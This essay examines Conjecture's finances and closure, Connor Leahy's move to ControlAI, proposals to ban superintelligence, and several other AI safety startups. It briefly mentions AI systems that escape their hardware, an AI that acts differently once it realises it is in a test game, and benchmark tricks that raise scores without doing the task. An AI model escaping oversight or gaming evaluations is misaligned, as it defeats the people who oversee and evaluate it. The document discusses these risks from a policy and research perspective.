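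The list of company filings gives this explanation some support but is inconclusive. Conjecture filed shareholder resolutions and articles of association in January 2024, as companies often do before they issue a new class of shares. Its annual statement to the register contained no updates in March 2024 but did in March 2025, which would fit a change in the shareholders between those dates. But a British company has to report newly issued shares within a month, and Endole lists no such report for 2024. Endole also shows only one shareholder, although the critics had written that venture investors owned about a third of the company. The list may be incomplete, or the investors may not yet have received their shares and the accountants only reclassified their money as equity. Some lenders may also have given up their claims.

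The debt of £21.1 million, about $27 million at the exchange rate of late 2023, was much larger than the roughly $10 million that Conjecture reportedly received in 2022. Conjecture probably received more money later, which the critics had said was possible. The $10 million was only about £8 million, and Conjecture could hardly have employed more than twenty people for most of two years and still had £7.7 million in the bank. Some of the liabilities may not have been investment, however, so $27 million is only a rough guide to the total raised.

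If the liabilities were mostly investors' money at face value, the company had lost at least £12.2 million by the end of 2023, less than two years after it was incorporated. That is more than £6 million a year, so its spending had already slowed in 2024.

### How the money lasted until 2026

Runway is cash divided by the rate at which a company uses it up. For Conjecture at the end of 2024,

£2.86 million ÷ £4.8 million a year ≈ 0.6 years,

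or about seven months. At that rate the money would have run out in early August 2025. Conjecture was still advertising for partners that month, filed its 2024 accounts in October, and was an active company on the register in January 2026. Leahy announced the end in March 2026, more than fourteen months after the date of the balance sheet.

Part of the difference may come from assets other than cash, which were worth almost £1.5 million. The accounts summary does not itemize them, but a research company's assets often include tax credits and unpaid customer bills that later become cash. If Conjecture had collected the full amount and paid its £376,000 of liabilities, it would have had just under £4 million to spend, extending its runway to about ten months, until late October 2025.

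The company must therefore have cut its costs, earned more or raised more money. To make £2.86 million last until mid-March 2026 without new income, it would have had to halve its spending to about £2.4 million a year. If costs fell in proportion to staff, that would have meant a team of ten or eleven. If its other assets are included, cutting spending by about a third would have been enough. The accounts for 2025, due by September 30, 2026, cover most of this period, and their figures for staff, cash and share capital would help show which of the three happened.

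### The closure and its causes

Leahy announced the closure in *Conjecture: A Retrospective*, an essay on his newsletter, and said he was joining the campaign group ControlAI. According to *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, which summarizes the essay, Conjecture closed after changing its product in 2025. In August of that year the company still described Tactics as the foundation of cognitive emulation, so the change either came later in the year or left the research agenda officially in place.

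The summary presents the 2025 pivot as an example of how limited funding and commercial competition can redirect a safety company's research. The summarizer drew this lesson from the essay, and Leahy may not have put it that way. The accounts support the part about funding, since a company with seven months' cash has to find customers or investors quickly. The evidence for competition is more circumstantial. Conjecture was asking businesses to build automations step by step while general AI agents were rapidly becoming able to do the same work from a written request.

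The summary attributes mostly political views to Leahy himself. He thought technology had developed faster than the institutions needed to govern it, and that technical progress alone would not be enough. He still wanted technology to serve people, but now saw government decisions and civic action as the way to influence the outcome. These views explain his next job better than they explain why the company failed. He had held similar ones while Conjecture was operating, and the company's 2023 reply to its critics had already called for a ban on superintelligence. A profitable Conjecture could have continued without him, or he could have campaigned while running it, as he had for years. The shortage of money is probably a better explanation of why the company closed when it did.

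### Whether the for-profit plan worked

The plan raised the eight-figure sum the founders had wanted. The company kept operating for more than three years after the FTX Future Fund closed, while many grant-funded projects were struggling to replace lost funding. Venture capital paid for Conjecture's 2022 interpretability research, including the sparse autoencoder report, and for its attempt at cognitive emulation.

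The products were then supposed to sustain the research, but they did not. Leahy had expected this to be easy. He was right that existing models could support many new products, but other companies could use the same models, and Verbalize entered a market that already had a good free alternative. He had also hoped to be spending a billion dollars on research within five years. In the third year, the company's cash fell by £4.8 million, a decline it could not sustain.

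Founder control did not solve the problem either. Sid Black was a registered director alongside Leahy by April 2023 but resigned that December, leaving Leahy as the sole director. No investor could force a change of direction, but the company still changed its product in 2025, when its cash was running low. The critics had proposed that voting control pass to an independent board once the company reached a certain value or AGI seemed close. That might have reassured people who distrusted Leahy, but it would not have brought in revenue.

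The critics were right that Conjecture lacked a convincing way to combine profit and safety. They had also expected it to get stuck on its products and add to the race by building larger language models, which was the outcome they feared most. Instead it built software around language models and then closed. It may have avoided building larger models as much for lack of money as on principle, since Leahy and Alfour wrote in 2024 that they could not afford to train even the "empty" language model they wanted for their research.

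The critics had warned that a large staff would make it harder for Conjecture to change direction, but the cost of the staff turned out to matter more. Conjecture had already changed direction by the time they wrote, though it lost many of its interpretability researchers in the process. When the critique appeared, the company had at least 22 employees, up from four in late 2021, and the critics recommended freezing junior hiring and perhaps shrinking the team. The £7.7 million it held at the end of 2023 was enough for about nineteen months at its 2024 rate of spending. At half that rate, the money would have lasted until early 2027.

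## From research company to political campaign

In March 2026 Leahy joined ControlAI, a campaign group whose founder came from Conjecture's staff and which had worked alongside Conjecture for more than two years. Conjecture had been lobbying governments since 2023, when one of its executives argued that safer designs such as cognitive emulation could not compete unless governments restricted everyone else.

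### Lobbying from inside Conjecture

Leahy became a public figure in the months after ChatGPT's release. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May he signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The anonymous *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* linked to eight press interviews with him and said he did a lot of outreach to British policymakers.

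Andrea Miotti, Conjecture's head of strategy and governance, wrote the detailed proposals. In July 2023 Conjecture published his recommendations for the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new British government team that later became the AI Safety Institute. He discussed two limits on the computation used to train a model. Developers would have to accept audits and close monitoring above the lower limit, and training above the higher one would be illegal by default.

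The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Akash Wasil (2023) described three possible outcomes. An "insufficient" summit would endorse voluntary measures that left companies to govern themselves. At an "adequate" summit, governments would acknowledge the risk of extinction and agree in principle to limit the growth of AI systems. At an "excellent" one, they would agree on actual limits.

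Miotti was particularly critical of responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises to test its models for dangerous abilities and add safeguards as the models improve. In other hazardous industries a company has to show that its plans are safe, but under these policies it could continue until an auditor showed that a model was dangerous. A company could also break its policy if it thought a competitor was taking greater risks.

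Leahy attended the summit after warning that it might achieve very little. It produced the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union recognized that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm but set no limits on training it. By Miotti's standard this was close to insufficient, though the United States and China had at least signed the same text.

### Who founded ControlAI

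Miotti listed both ControlAI and Conjecture as affiliations on the summit paper, but only Conjecture on a paper finished a few weeks earlier. ControlAI therefore existed before the summit, and Miotti belonged to both organizations for a time.

Sources disagree about whether Leahy was also a founder. Longterm Wiki's *Personnel*, an online database, lists him as a co-founder from November 2023 and marks this as "confirmed" with 95 percent confidence. An AI model made that check by reading a single source, so the figure can only show that the source contains the claim. The date is also too late, because Miotti was using the ControlAI name before the summit.

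ControlAI's *About Us* names Miotti as founder and chief executive and mentions no co-founder. The host of the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI* also introduced him as the founder, though hosts usually take such details from their guests. Leahy advised ControlAI before he became its US Director. Most likely, Miotti founded the group while still at Conjecture and Leahy supported it from the start, which would explain why someone called Leahy a co-founder.

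Unlike Conjecture, ControlAI is a nonprofit. In Britain it is a company limited by guarantee, which usually has no shares, only members who promise to pay a small sum if the company fails. In the United States it is a 501(c)(4), a tax-exempt organization that may lobby far more than an ordinary charity.

The clearest links between Conjecture and ControlAI are the people who worked at both. Besides Miotti and Leahy, Adam Shimi, who had run Conjecture's Refine program, became a policy researcher at ControlAI. He was one of nine people on a staff list from before Leahy joined. There is no public evidence that Conjecture funded ControlAI, but if it was still paying Miotti's salary in late 2023, it was in effect helping to pay for starting the group.

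### From one legal laboratory to a general ban

The earliest full proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), called for a single international laboratory that would be the only institution in the world legally allowed to develop advanced AI. Everyone else would have to keep each training run below 10²⁴ operations, counting every addition and multiplication. By common estimates, training GPT-4 had taken about twenty times that many.

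An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. With 1,000 of them, a company would reach the limit in

10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. Few organizations had that many chips, and most AI companies rented them from cloud providers. Member governments would order the providers to block larger runs, and each government would verify that the others had done so. Later they would track advanced chips in a central directory and refuse to export them, or the equipment for making them, to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

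The consortium would start with models at about the level of GPT-4 and try to make equally capable ones that were provably safe. It would build more powerful models only after that succeeded. It would keep its computers off the internet, divide its scientists into separate groups and monitor their private lives. This was Conjecture's infohazard policy on a much larger scale, and people who leaked information could go to prison. Members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific and medical discoveries.

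Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledged that one laboratory might be less inventive than many, so they allowed for a network of fewer than ten laboratories. They also acknowledged that admitting researchers from every member country would make secrets harder to protect. They did not address whether governments could be persuaded to agree, though they suggested that the United States and a few allies might begin with national bans.

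Miotti also proposed an emergency "kill switch" that governments could use to stop a training run or withdraw a model from use. Regulators would hold regular drills to measure how long this took. He wanted companies working between a lower threshold and the cap to prove that their systems were safe before building them.

In October 2024, ControlAI's staff published *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years. In its first phase, countries would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems and systems that could escape from the computers they run on. Developers would need a license to train large models and would have to show in advance what their systems could not do. National regulators could stop a project, prosecute the people responsible or, in extreme cases, dissolve the company. Data centers would need ways to shut models down.

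The second phase would create international institutions, including a joint research project called GUARD, to keep the rules from collapsing under rivalry between countries. In the third phase, researchers would learn to measure intelligence and to engineer AI that was safe by design. Much of Conjecture's technical program reappeared in this phase. The plan would make the company's idea of a bounded system a legal requirement, and it placed the research Conjecture had tried to do in a few years after a ban lasting decades.

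Later that autumn Leahy, Alfour and colleagues at Conjecture and ControlAI published *The Compendium* to collect in one place their arguments about the race to build AGI and how to avoid a catastrophe. It was mainly a case for action and did not set out a separate system of enforcement. Leahy presented it to a wider audience that November in the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* (2024).

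ControlAI now makes a simpler demand. Its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligent AI anywhere, and defines such AI as more powerful than any individual, company or nation.

| Proposal | What it would ban | Who would enforce it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ operations outside the consortium | Member governments | Cloud providers, chip tracking, export controls |
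| *A Narrow Path* | Superintelligence for 20 years; AI that improves AI or can escape; large models without a license | National regulators, later backed by international institutions | Licenses, proof of limits, shutdowns, prosecution |
| *The Compendium* | No separate legal design | None specified | Public argument |
| ControlAI, current campaign | Superintelligent AI anywhere | National governments under an international agreement | Mutual verification, with few public details |

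The current demand is the easiest to explain to a politician but the hardest to apply, because nobody can measure whether a planned system will be more powerful than a nation. A law would still need technical limits like those in the earlier plans, since an inspector can count chips and estimate how many operations they performed.

### What the campaign has achieved

ControlAI began briefing British parliamentarians in September 2024. According to ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, 126 of the first 140 briefings were with parliamentarians and 14 were with staff only. About 42 percent of the sample sat in the House of Commons, 35 percent in the House of Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The group now says it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany, and that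 over 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers support its campaign.

These figures all come from ControlAI, but the list of British supporters is public and easy to check. Fortune (2026) also reported more than 125 British supporters in July and described Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the House of Lords, as leading the effort. The two houses of Parliament have over 1,400 members in total, so fewer than one in ten had signed.

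ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, then asks the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". A lawmaker could sign this and still want companies to build superintelligence under strict rules, so the British signatures do not show support for a ban. The home page is misleading because it displays the number of supporters under a call for prohibition.

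In its German statement, ControlAI does ask for an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence, and names one supporter. The text names "Canada" as the country that should negotiate the agreement, so someone probably copied it from the Canadian version. If so, the Canadian version also includes the request for a ban, and its signatures are better evidence of support for one than the larger British total.

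*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* compared the British campaign with eight others, including Greenpeace's Climate Vote and the Conservative Environment Network. ControlAI had recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year, a rate matched by only two of the others, both of which had much greater resources. The evaluators concluded that giving ControlAI more money was probably among the most cost-effective options for people who take the risk of extinction seriously.

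At 94 new supporters a year, ControlAI would have had about 170 by July 2026, so either recruitment had slowed or the evaluators measured a particularly good period. Recruiting supporters is also only a first step toward a law. The Big Ask, one of the two campaigns that recruited supporters at a similar pace, was Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. ControlAI's campaign has not yet led to a law. The group drafted a bill with lawyers' help, presented it to the prime minister's office, and is still asking parliamentarians to introduce it.

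In September 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill for the kind of ban ControlAI wants, which Congress has not passed. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence and create a Cabinet department to police the industry. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* compared to the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. ControlAI says it has drafted a bill for the United States, but there is no evidence that Sanders and Casar used it.

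The proposals have had some influence on scholars. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review that recommends its own treaty, cites the consortium paper, the summit paper and a third by Miotti and Wasil on a global cap. It cites them in a long list of other treaty proposals, so the citations are evidence that people in the field read the papers, but not that the papers changed anyone's plans.

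### The case for leaving technical work

Time was the most important consideration. In 2022 Leahy thought AGI might be five years away, and IBTimes UK's *AI Whistleblower Warns Superintelligence Could Overtake Human Control by 2027* reported in July 2026 that he thought superintelligence could arrive sooner than expected. But he had also estimated that rebuilding human intuition from parts people could understand would take about 50 years. If both estimates are roughly right, a research program like Conjecture's cannot finish in time, however good it is. A 20-year ban would give researchers something like the decades Ord assumed in 2014.

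Conjecture also had far too few people and too little money to compete. A campaign needs much less. Most of ControlAI's early briefings took two staff and almost no computing power. An earlier version of ControlAI's website said that the group operated "like a startup" and valued "real-world results over long-term research".

More money would not have solved the problem of competition. Hausenloy and colleagues wrote that safer designs carry a "safety tax", because connecting a system to the internet or giving it more computing power makes it both more useful and more dangerous. They listed cognitive emulation among the designs that could not compete with opaque models using more computation. From 2023 onward, people who accepted this argument thought the technical plan depended on political limits.

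ControlAI thought the obstacle in politics was partly a lack of information. It says most lawmakers had never heard of superintelligent AI. Others may have been worried but kept quiet because they expected colleagues to find the subject ridiculous. The group therefore asked for public signatures, hoping to create what it calls common knowledge, where each lawmaker knows about the risk and knows that the others know. Signing is safer for a politician who sees a former defense secretary and a former AI minister already on the list.

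This is a good argument for doing more political work, but it doesn't show that technical researchers in general should stop. Writing and enforcing laws requires people who can test models and define what is illegal, and if a ban failed, the world would depend on whatever technical methods existed by then. Conjecture was also running out of money when Leahy moved to politics, so the decision to close it was not entirely a free choice.

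### Objections and replies

Some people in AI safety feared that advocacy would damage its supporters' technical credibility. One reader checked the factual claims in the introduction to *A Narrow Path* and judged about half of them accurate and properly supported. The plan supported its claim that AI could rival humanity, for example, by citing an article in which a psychologist had given ChatGPT an IQ test. The reader thought the claim was probably true, and that the standard of evidence was normal for advocacy but lower than usual for LessWrong.

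Leahy may have had little credibility of this kind to lose, since Conjecture's published work had disappointed many researchers. ControlAI also relies less on its own expertise than on warnings from prominent scientists and the heads of AI companies. But a campaign that drafts laws still needs technical judgment. One reader said the plan's ban on AI improving other AI was too unpopular to pass. One of the plan's authors replied that the ban covered only "found systems", which are produced by mathematical optimization rather than written by people. The reader pointed out that this would include ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system. The definition excludes most ordinary software, but the ban could still make it illegal for an AI company to use a coding assistant in its research.

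A campaign against AI companies could also turn safety into a partisan issue or drive away people who might have helped. When a reader of *The Compendium* objected to its hostile prologue, Leahy and colleagues replied that the tone was deliberate and that they were waiting to see whether it put people off. There is little sign of polarization in Britain so far, since the supporters there include Conservative, Labour, Liberal Democrat and Plaid Cymru politicians. The risk is greater in the United States, where Leahy now works. A progressive senator and a progressive House Democrat put forward the September bill, and opponents could easily come to see a ban as a left-wing cause.

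The most difficult objection is that nobody could enforce a ban for long. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so a fixed cap permits more powerful systems every year. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability halves annually. To keep the same ability out of reach for 20 years, governments would have to lower a cap of 10²⁴ operations to

10²⁴ ÷ 2²⁰ ≈ 10¹⁸,

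which a single H100 could perform in about 40 minutes. They would have to monitor almost every powerful computer in the world.

Hausenloy and colleagues anticipated part of this and proposed lowering the cap over time. The calculation is also somewhat unfair to them, because researchers discover many of these savings by running large experiments, which a ban would stop. *A Narrow Path* forbids particular abilities as well as limiting computation, but inspectors would find a forbidden ability much harder to detect than a building full of chips.

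Cooperation between rival countries may be harder still. One critic who examined how *A Narrow Path* would work in China thought it depended too much on independent regulators, which China's political system does not readily allow. Local officials might protect a successful laboratory in their region, as some had protected polluting factories by underreporting emissions. A company could train several models below the limit and merge them. Once China could make enough of its own advanced chips, it would have less to lose by leaving the treaty.

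The critic still thought an agreement was possible and suggested learning from China's nuclear power industry. The industry's regulators are not independent of the Communist Party, but international inspectors work alongside them and can check what they report. A treaty could similarly depend on inspections and offer members access to advanced chips and a share of the benefits. The chips would be most attractive while China still needed to import them, so delay would weaken the offer.

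## Other safety startups that changed business, closed or went quiet

Conjecture closed when it was short of money and its chief executive was turning to politics. Other young safety organizations gave up their first plans for different reasons. Encultured AI and Leap Labs moved into new markets, Arkose could not raise money for another year, and Coordinal Research stopped after AI companies released tools that did much of the same work.

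### From a video game to health care

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, founded Encultured AI with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and Nick Hay. In 2022 Encultured AI described itself as a for-profit company with a public-benefit mission. It planned to build a video game that people would play for fun and that would also serve as a platform for AI safety experiments.

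Suppose thousands of players have built a town in the game, and a laboratory adds an experimental AI as another player. The AI might wreck buildings or gradually change how people treat each other in ways they dislike. If it spoils the fun, the laboratory has a warning not to let it act on its own in the real world. Encultured hoped eventually to challenge the leading laboratories to produce an AI whose behavior in the game people would endorse. The founders expected profit and safety to coincide, because both depended on players enjoying themselves.

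Readers of the plan pointed out that a capable AI might realize it was in a game and behave differently elsewhere. They also doubted that Encultured could make a successful game. One reader, who had been on several failed amateur teams, saw no job advertisement for a game designer. He or she put the chance that the company would give up within a year at about 80 percent, but had not noticed that the team included a developer with 12 years at the game company Valve. A designer of cooperative games replied that experience with established kinds of game might not help much with a new one.

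By 2024 Encultured had stopped working on its game and was doing business as HealthcareAgents. Critch explained to a reader that the company collects a patient's medical records in one place, researches a health question with its own AI tools, and suggests questions for a doctor's appointment. It does not train AI on sensitive patient data, and patients can have their data deleted. Encultured's *Client waitlist form for patients & clinicians interested in AI-assisted healthcare* also offered support for clinicians and listed several brand names the company was testing in advertisements, including BayesMed and CureWith.

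Encultured AI almost chose health care first. In 2022 it considered making products such as prosthetics, which would have raised practical questions about how a machine should help a person. It chose the game instead because privacy laws made health data hard to obtain. Its later service largely avoids that obstacle because patients ask the company to gather their records, and the company does not need those records for training.

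Critch (2024), in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, attributed the move to his view of the risks. He thought there was an 80 percent chance of AGI before the end of 2029, and an 85 percent chance that humanity would not survive its development. He assigned 35 of those 85 points to people losing control of one of the first AGI systems, and the other 50 to a slower process in which companies automate one industry after another until the economy no longer needs people.

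Critch wanted industries that serve people, such as healthcare and education, to gain enough from AI to have the money and political influence to defend human interests, and he hoped HealthcareAgents would contribute. Hospitals and schools would have no purpose in an economy of machines, though mines, factories and freight companies could in principle supply one. Critch thought many others were already working on loss of control, so he spent only 1 to 1.5 days a week on it.

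One reader asked how people could keep such influence without economic, political or military power to enforce it. Critch answered that people would need some economic or political power over machines to survive, and that he was working to raise the 15 percent chance that they would. Another reader expected machines to grow so much faster that any industry specific to humans would become tiny and easy to ignore. Even if Critch is right about the danger, one company that helps patients prepare for appointments can hardly affect the balance between whole industries. He also had a more modest reason, that he would find it rewarding to help people with their health whatever happened to the world.

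In 2024, a reader asked for a post-mortem of the game to find out whether another team should take up the idea. Critch's essay mentions the game only as a stage between game theory research and health care in his search for ways to reduce risks from many interacting AI systems. It gives no player numbers, costs or results from tests of AI systems. The company clearly pivoted, but outsiders cannot tell whether the game failed or the founders came to prefer something else. A shortage of donor money is a less likely cause here than elsewhere, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) named Tallinn as the largest funder in two of that year's grant rounds. Critch's website lists him as the company's full-time chief executive.

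### From explaining models to finding patterns in data

Jessica Rumbelow founded Leap Laboratories in 2023 with Jugal Patel, who had a background in finance and operations. In 2019 she was building AI systems for pathology and wondered what they had learned from their training data. According to the company, she found that her models had sometimes learned things she did not know. Her later work on glitch tokens, strings of text that make a language model behave strangely, attracted wide interest.

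Leap Labs, Rumbelow's company, set out to build a "universal interpretability engine". A user would give it a model, ideally with its training data, and it would return an explanation of what the model had learned. Conjecture had examined the internals of particular language models, whereas Leap Labs wanted methods that assumed as little as possible about a model's design, so that they would still work on the next year's models. The company expected governments to require audits of powerful AI and hoped that every leading laboratory would eventually use its system. It called AI for scientific progress "an important side quest".

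Leap Labs combined charitable and commercial funding. Open Philanthropy's *Leap Labs Interpretability Research* records a $230,000 grant for research on interpretability methods that apply to any model. According to *Jessica Rumbelow*, a funder's summary of a seed grant, Rumbelow planned to support long-term research through commercial applications, much as Conjecture did.

The side quest then became the business. *The Discovery Engine* describes a system that combines deep learning with interpretability to find complicated relationships in a dataset. Suppose a seed company has records from 400 fields, half wet and half dry. Fertilizer raises the yield by 1 ton per hectare in the wet fields and lowers it by 0.8 tons in the dry ones. The average effect is only 0.1 tons, so someone who looked only at the average might conclude that fertilizer hardly matters. A neural network could learn that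 fertilizer's effect depends on how wet the field is, and an interpretability method could turn this into a hypothesis the company's scientists can test.

Leap Labs says the system needs only hundreds of samples, is hundreds of times faster than manual analysis, and explores the data without bias or assumptions. The last claim is too strong, because whoever collected the data decided what to measure. The network may also find a pattern that is misleading about cause, for instance if farmers put more fertilizer on land that was already better. Advice posted alongside Leap Labs' *Scientific Discovery in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* is to repeat an analysis on different subsets of the data and to start with artificial data whose true relationships are known. Conjecture had started with such data in its work on sparse autoencoders.

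Leap Labs chose agricultural biology and materials science as its first markets. Pharmaceuticals is harder to enter, and Leap Labs saw agriculture as a way in because the two fields have similar data and large companies such as Bayer work in both. In a job advertisement, Leap Labs described itself as a startup that uses interpretability research to speed up scientific discovery.

The company at first wanted to explain powerful models built by others and expose their faults. With the Discovery Engine, it uses the same method to explain models in order to learn about crops or materials. Some techniques may carry over, but explaining a crop model does not show whether a laboratory's chatbot is safe.

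Leap Labs presents scientific discovery as the great promise of AI, and it had always wanted to speed up narrow scientific systems while slowing down dangerous general ones. The switch also made commercial sense, though Leap Labs has not given this as its reason. Only a few companies train the most powerful models, and some, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have their own interpretability teams, whereas thousands of companies have data they don't fully understand. Leap Labs' public materials describe a small team with an office in London but do not show how well the product sells.

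### A recruiter that funders would not support

Arkose was a nonprofit that tried to interest experienced machine learning researchers, such as professors and research engineers, in AI safety. It wanted people who already had strong publications, whereas Conjecture's Refine program had looked for unusual thinkers who might invent new research agendas. Arkose's staff spoke to each researcher about the risks of advanced AI, the main research directions, and what they might do next.

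The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists a recommended grant of $683,000 for Arkose. Arkose began holding calls with professionals in December 2023, and in 2024 it announced that Victoria Brook would replace Vael Gates as executive director. By June 2025 its staff had spoken to 311 professionals, 179 of whom they found by emailing people who had published at three leading machine learning conferences. According to Arkose, the calls averaged 37 minutes, and 96 percent of the professionals had only one.

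Arkose reported that 78 percent of participants said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. But only 52 percent of the 311 participants had filled in the survey, so about 126 people, or 41 percent of the total, said this. If everyone who did not reply had also benefited, the share would be 89 percent. The true share is between 41 and 89 percent, and probably below 78 percent, because people who found a call useless are less likely to answer the survey.

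Arkose considered a call a great outcome if it brought forward a senior researcher's involvement by one to three months. At two months each, 126 people would contribute 21 extra years of work if they all went on to work on safety full-time. That is a lot to assume of professors with their own laboratories and students. A survey six months after the call found that participants had taken a variety of concrete steps, but Arkose could not publish all of its evidence.

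In 2025 Arkose appealed for $200,000. Together with its remaining cash, this would have paid for another year and 300 to 800 more calls, or $250 to $667 of new money per call. Several funders had said that Arkose fell just short of their standard. On the crowdfunding site Manifund, Arkose received a conditional offer of $8,000 and later withdrew its request.

The staff then announced that they were closing for lack of money. They had applied to all the major funders of this kind of work and several minor ones. They had little cash left to redesign the program and almost no feedback, so they would have been guessing what funders wanted. When a reader asked why funders had not been persuaded, Arkose could only suggest that funders might have worried that poor outreach would put senior researchers off the subject.

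The immediate cause is therefore clear, but not the funders' reasons. The funders may have doubted the survey, seen private evidence that the calls achieved little, or had better uses for the money. AI Safety Support, a group that advised newcomers to the field, had closed earlier. One person who commented on its announcement blamed the closure entirely on lack of funding and said such a group is hard to restart because people who don't get paid tend to quit and move on.

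### A research tool that better models overtook

Coordinal Research started later than the others, in the winter of 2024–25, and its founder published an unusually detailed post-mortem in 2026. The founder started it just after finishing the MATS training program and quitting a job as a machine learning engineer. The aim was to automate safety research. A researcher would ask its system to repeat an experiment from a paper with one change. The system would set up a computer, write the code, run the experiment and return a report with a record of what it had done. The founder expected AI to speed up all research anyway and wanted safety research to benefit sooner.

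During the first half of 2025, the founder and a partner, Jacques, applied for several grants without success. The founder spent about $5,000 a month of personal savings while waiting for decisions. An investor who had earlier turned them down then agreed to back the project, and they raised $125,000 through a SAFE, a type of convertible funding. The founder wrote that more than half of such a sum goes on computing and contractors. That leaves at most $62,500, or about $5,200 a month each for two people over half a year, which is very little in the San Francisco Bay Area.

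In September the company joined an accelerator, a program that prepares startups for investors. The founder concluded that investors would put significant money into a safety company only if it gave up much of its safety vision, and that they would mostly fund security software. Jacques and the founder separated in October. A new partner, Leo, joined in November and left in late January 2026. The founder thought both separations were right and should have happened sooner, though each took time and legal work.

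As part of a last attempt to prove the idea, the founder then ran Coordinal's system on RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks from the evaluator METR. On each task, a score of 0 means no improvement on the starting program, and 1 matches a strong reference solution. Coordinal's average rose from 0.547 to 1.624 in a month. The computing cost about $30,000, almost a quarter of what the company had raised. The system used Claude Sonnet 4 throughout, so the gain came from better software around the model.

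The results were less uniform than the average suggests, since only three of the seven tasks ended significantly above the reference solution. If the other four had scored exactly 1, those three would have had to average about 2.5 to produce the overall average. Still, six of the seven reliably gave real results, free of technical faults and of tricks that raised the score without doing the task. The founder later noted that newer models had matched or beaten these scores, so there was little point in continuing.

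The other part was a web application that any researcher could use. In mid-February a friend tried it and couldn't work out the interface, because there were too many settings and it was unclear how large a project the system could handle. The founder was burned out by then and decided to stop unless someone paid for the work. Coefficient Giving had asked for and received a $1 million budget proposal, which covered three engineers or researchers, contractors, a part-time operations chief and $250,000 of computing. It declined in April, citing too little research experience.

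Coordinal faced growing competition throughout. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, replaced an early version of Coordinal's system and later added much the same function as the founder's tool for managing several agents at once. Other companies added oversight features like Coordinal's. The founder concluded that outsiders find it very hard to make a difference with general tools, because the large laboratories will build most of them faster anyway.

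In the post-mortem, the founder also blamed their own decisions. They tried to be manager, researcher and infrastructure engineer at once, often alone, and showed the work to almost no one because it never seemed good enough. They refused to estimate how much the project would reduce the risk from AI because they thought such numbers were meaningless, but later decided they should probably have given funders an estimate anyway. They regretted not starting on RE-Bench six to ten months earlier, when the results might have impressed funders.

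Coordinal's founder suggested that a grant too small for the work can do more harm than good, because it keeps people trying without letting them finish. Coordinal's history partly supports this, but the same $125,000 paid for the experiments that the founder wished had come first. The company might therefore have achieved a good deal with more discipline, even without more money. A larger grant would not have stopped Anthropic from improving Claude Code. Coordinal is now dormant. Its founder does contract work on automation and was leaning toward automated philosophy or advocacy next.

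### Two startups without a documented outcome

Aligned AI and Orthogonal had both published ambitious plans and raised money by the end of 2023. Neither has announced a closure or a change of agenda, so it is unclear what became of them.

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman founded Aligned AI in Oxford to work on how an AI should extend human values to situations its training did not cover. In *We're Aligned AI, AMA* (2022), Armstrong called a solution to this problem "necessary and almost sufficient" for alignment. One reader complained that the case for Aligned AI announced an exciting development without explaining what it was.

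Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough*, described Aligned AI's main experiment, which used a simple video game called CoinRun. In the original version, the coin is always at the far right, so AI players learn to run right and often ignore a coin placed elsewhere. Aligned AI's method detected that new levels differed from the training levels, generated two possible goals, and tested which fitted better. After 50 examples, its player reached the coin 72 percent of the time, compared with a previous best of 59 percent and about 55 percent for random play. This was a real improvement, but working out whether the goal is a coin or a direction is far easier than working out what people value. Investors paid $730,000 for about 3 percent of the company, valuing it at $24 million.

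Tamsin Leake announced Orthogonal, a European nonprofit, in 2023. Its main scheme, QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval), was an attempt to define a safe goal for an AI mathematically. A person receives a file with a question, thinks for a fixed time and saves an answer. A formula then defines the AI's goal by the answers that person would have given to other questions, including questions about what people would want after long reflection. Leake expected significant progress within months to years. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's late-2023 grant list shows $438,000 and $275,000 for Orthogonal.

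Leake also called Conjecture's infohazard policy "a sensible precedent" for Orthogonal's rules on sharing research internally. This is some evidence that the policy eventually had the influence Conjecture wanted, though only on one small group.

### Comparing the causes

| Organization | What happened | Founders' or staff's explanation | What other evidence confirms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encultured AI | Moved from a game to health care | Industries that serve people need defending | The new service |
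| Leap Labs | Moved from AI audits to scientific discovery | Discovery is the great promise of AI | The new product and markets |
| Arkose | Closed in 2025 | Funders declined, mostly without reasons | An earlier grant recommendation |
| Coordinal | Went dormant in 2026 | Rival tools, too little money, cofounder splits, poor focus | Rival tools exist |

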